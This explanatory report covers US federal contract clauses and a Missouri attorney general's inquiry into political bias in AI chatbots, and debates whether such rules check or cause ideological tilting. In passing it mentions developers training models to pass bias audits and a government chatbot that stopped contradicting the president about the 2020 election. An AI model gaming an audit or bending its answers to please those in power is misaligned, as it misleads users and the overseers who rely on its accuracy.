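Under the American guidance, agencies may also ask what a vendor changed to comply with the rules of any other government. One example is China's rule on "core socialist values". Its baseline is a political doctrine, so a model that favours the official view complies. The guidance leaves out changes that a vendor makes to satisfy the US federal government, which are just as relevant to whether someone tilted the model.

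### What the contracts require

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) has the same title as the budget office's guidance, but its contract clause mostly concerns a system's effects rather than the developer's intent. Under the clause, a system's default behaviour must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", so a contractor could violate it through a bias that nobody intended. The clause also forbids intentional partisan framing in answers to general questions.

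The Energy Department's main baseline is equal treatment of every viewpoint, but the clause also requires accuracy. These conflict because a chatbot that corrects a false claim disfavours the viewpoint of people who believe it. Baker Botts, a law firm, saw a similar tension between neutrality and truthfulness in another agency's draft.

The department requires more proof than the budget office's minimum. Contractors must document tests for systematic bias, including matched prompts where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. On request, they must describe the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the system's behaviour. If a contractor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions or end the contract. The tests can show an effect and its size, and the prompts may reveal a rule, but the clause doesn't require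 evidence of why the developer made a change.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, first proposed stricter terms. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft of a contract clause, banned intentional partisan judgments but left out the order's exception for judgments that users can see. It named DEI as a dogma and required contractors to document known political biases on request. It also let the government use its own benchmarks to test a system at any time, without disclosing the data or methods.

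That hidden list would protect against developers training their models to pass the audit. But a contractor that failed couldn't check whether the government had tested both sides the same way. The civil liberties group EPIC and its partners warned that undefined standards and the government's own benchmarks could together pressure developers to change their models to suit an administration's political aims.

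Contractors had a different complaint about the revised draft of June 2026. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition that said its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. Palantir's point is also fair when applied to evidence, since a company that resells a model may have no access to its training data, rating instructions or internal messages.

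GSA's final clause is much weaker on neutrality. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency removed the ban on partisan judgments and most of the wording about unbiased principles. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, so the main baseline is facts and expert judgement. They must also report, within seven days, a material change that increases bias. The law firm Wiley says in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and that formal rulemaking is due to follow.

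The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, points out that contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the unbiased principles on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts and called the original requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Without a definition, a contractor can't be sure that any rule it writes will satisfy the government.

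### A ranking of presidents

State officials have gone further in demanding evidence of intention. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots had ranked the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had ranked Trump last, according to the attorney general's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*.

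If three chatbots ranked five presidents at random, all three would put Trump last about 1 time in 125, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the chatbots learn from much of the same text, so their agreement doesn't show that three companies made the same decision. The question also required them to put someone last, and Bailey's office reported no similar ranking on another subject.

Bailey's stated baseline was "objective historical facts", including Trump's decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, but no measurement shows how much that decision should count in a ranking on antisemitism. His legal argument, under Missouri's consumer protection law, used a different baseline, the companies' own advertising. If a company advertises its chatbot as neutral, a political lean could deceive customers whether or not anyone intended it. This argument avoids some of the difficulty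 of proving a motive, but a court would still have to define neutrality.

Bailey demanded that the companies explain whether their algorithms were "coached to treat political viewpoints differently" and hand over all internal records on how they select, curate or censor inputs. Such records could show what a developer intended and knew much better than a score could. But his letters also required documents explaining why the chatbots appeared to "deliberately" rank Trump low, which assumes part of what the records were supposed to establish.

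The libertarian magazine Reason described the inquiry as harassment of companies for failing to spread pro-Trump propaganda. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* compared it with subpoenas that the Republican congressman Jim Jordan had sent to 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. Platformer called Bailey's claim related but "logically opposite", because he objected that the companies restrained their chatbots too little on the subject of Trump.

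In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission requested comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

### Whether such rules check tilting or cause it

There is a good case that government rules can check tilting. Most chatbots lean left by American standards, and ordinary users can't demand to see a system prompt or a test report. A large buyer can, and can refuse to pay if the company misleads it. The Energy Department's clause names no ideology and would apply equally to a rightward lean. Even a company that never sells to the government might write its rules down more carefully if its competitors had to.

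The argument that such rules cause tilting depends on who judges compliance. If an official can suspend a model at any time under an undefined standard, the company can guess what the official would like and train the model accordingly, without being ordered to. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even GSA's final wording broadly, though he thought the shorter clause left less room for this. The Washington Post reported that the 2025 order also made Democrats fear that AI could start tilting to the right.

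Brookings found no evidence that the mainstream public chatbots had become more conservative in response to politics in Washington, and the Post still found most models leaning left in June 2026. But neither tested the versions that companies supply to the government and can configure differently. Without before-and-after results for those versions, outsiders can't tell whether government contracts have changed anything.

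Disclosure to the buyer also doesn't help much when the buyer has an interest in the answers. If an agency bought the model behind America.gov, the budget office's guidance would let it request the system prompt and any filters the vendor had added. But the agency would work for the president, whom the chatbot had stopped contradicting about the 2020 election, and the guidance doesn't require the agency to show those documents to anyone else.
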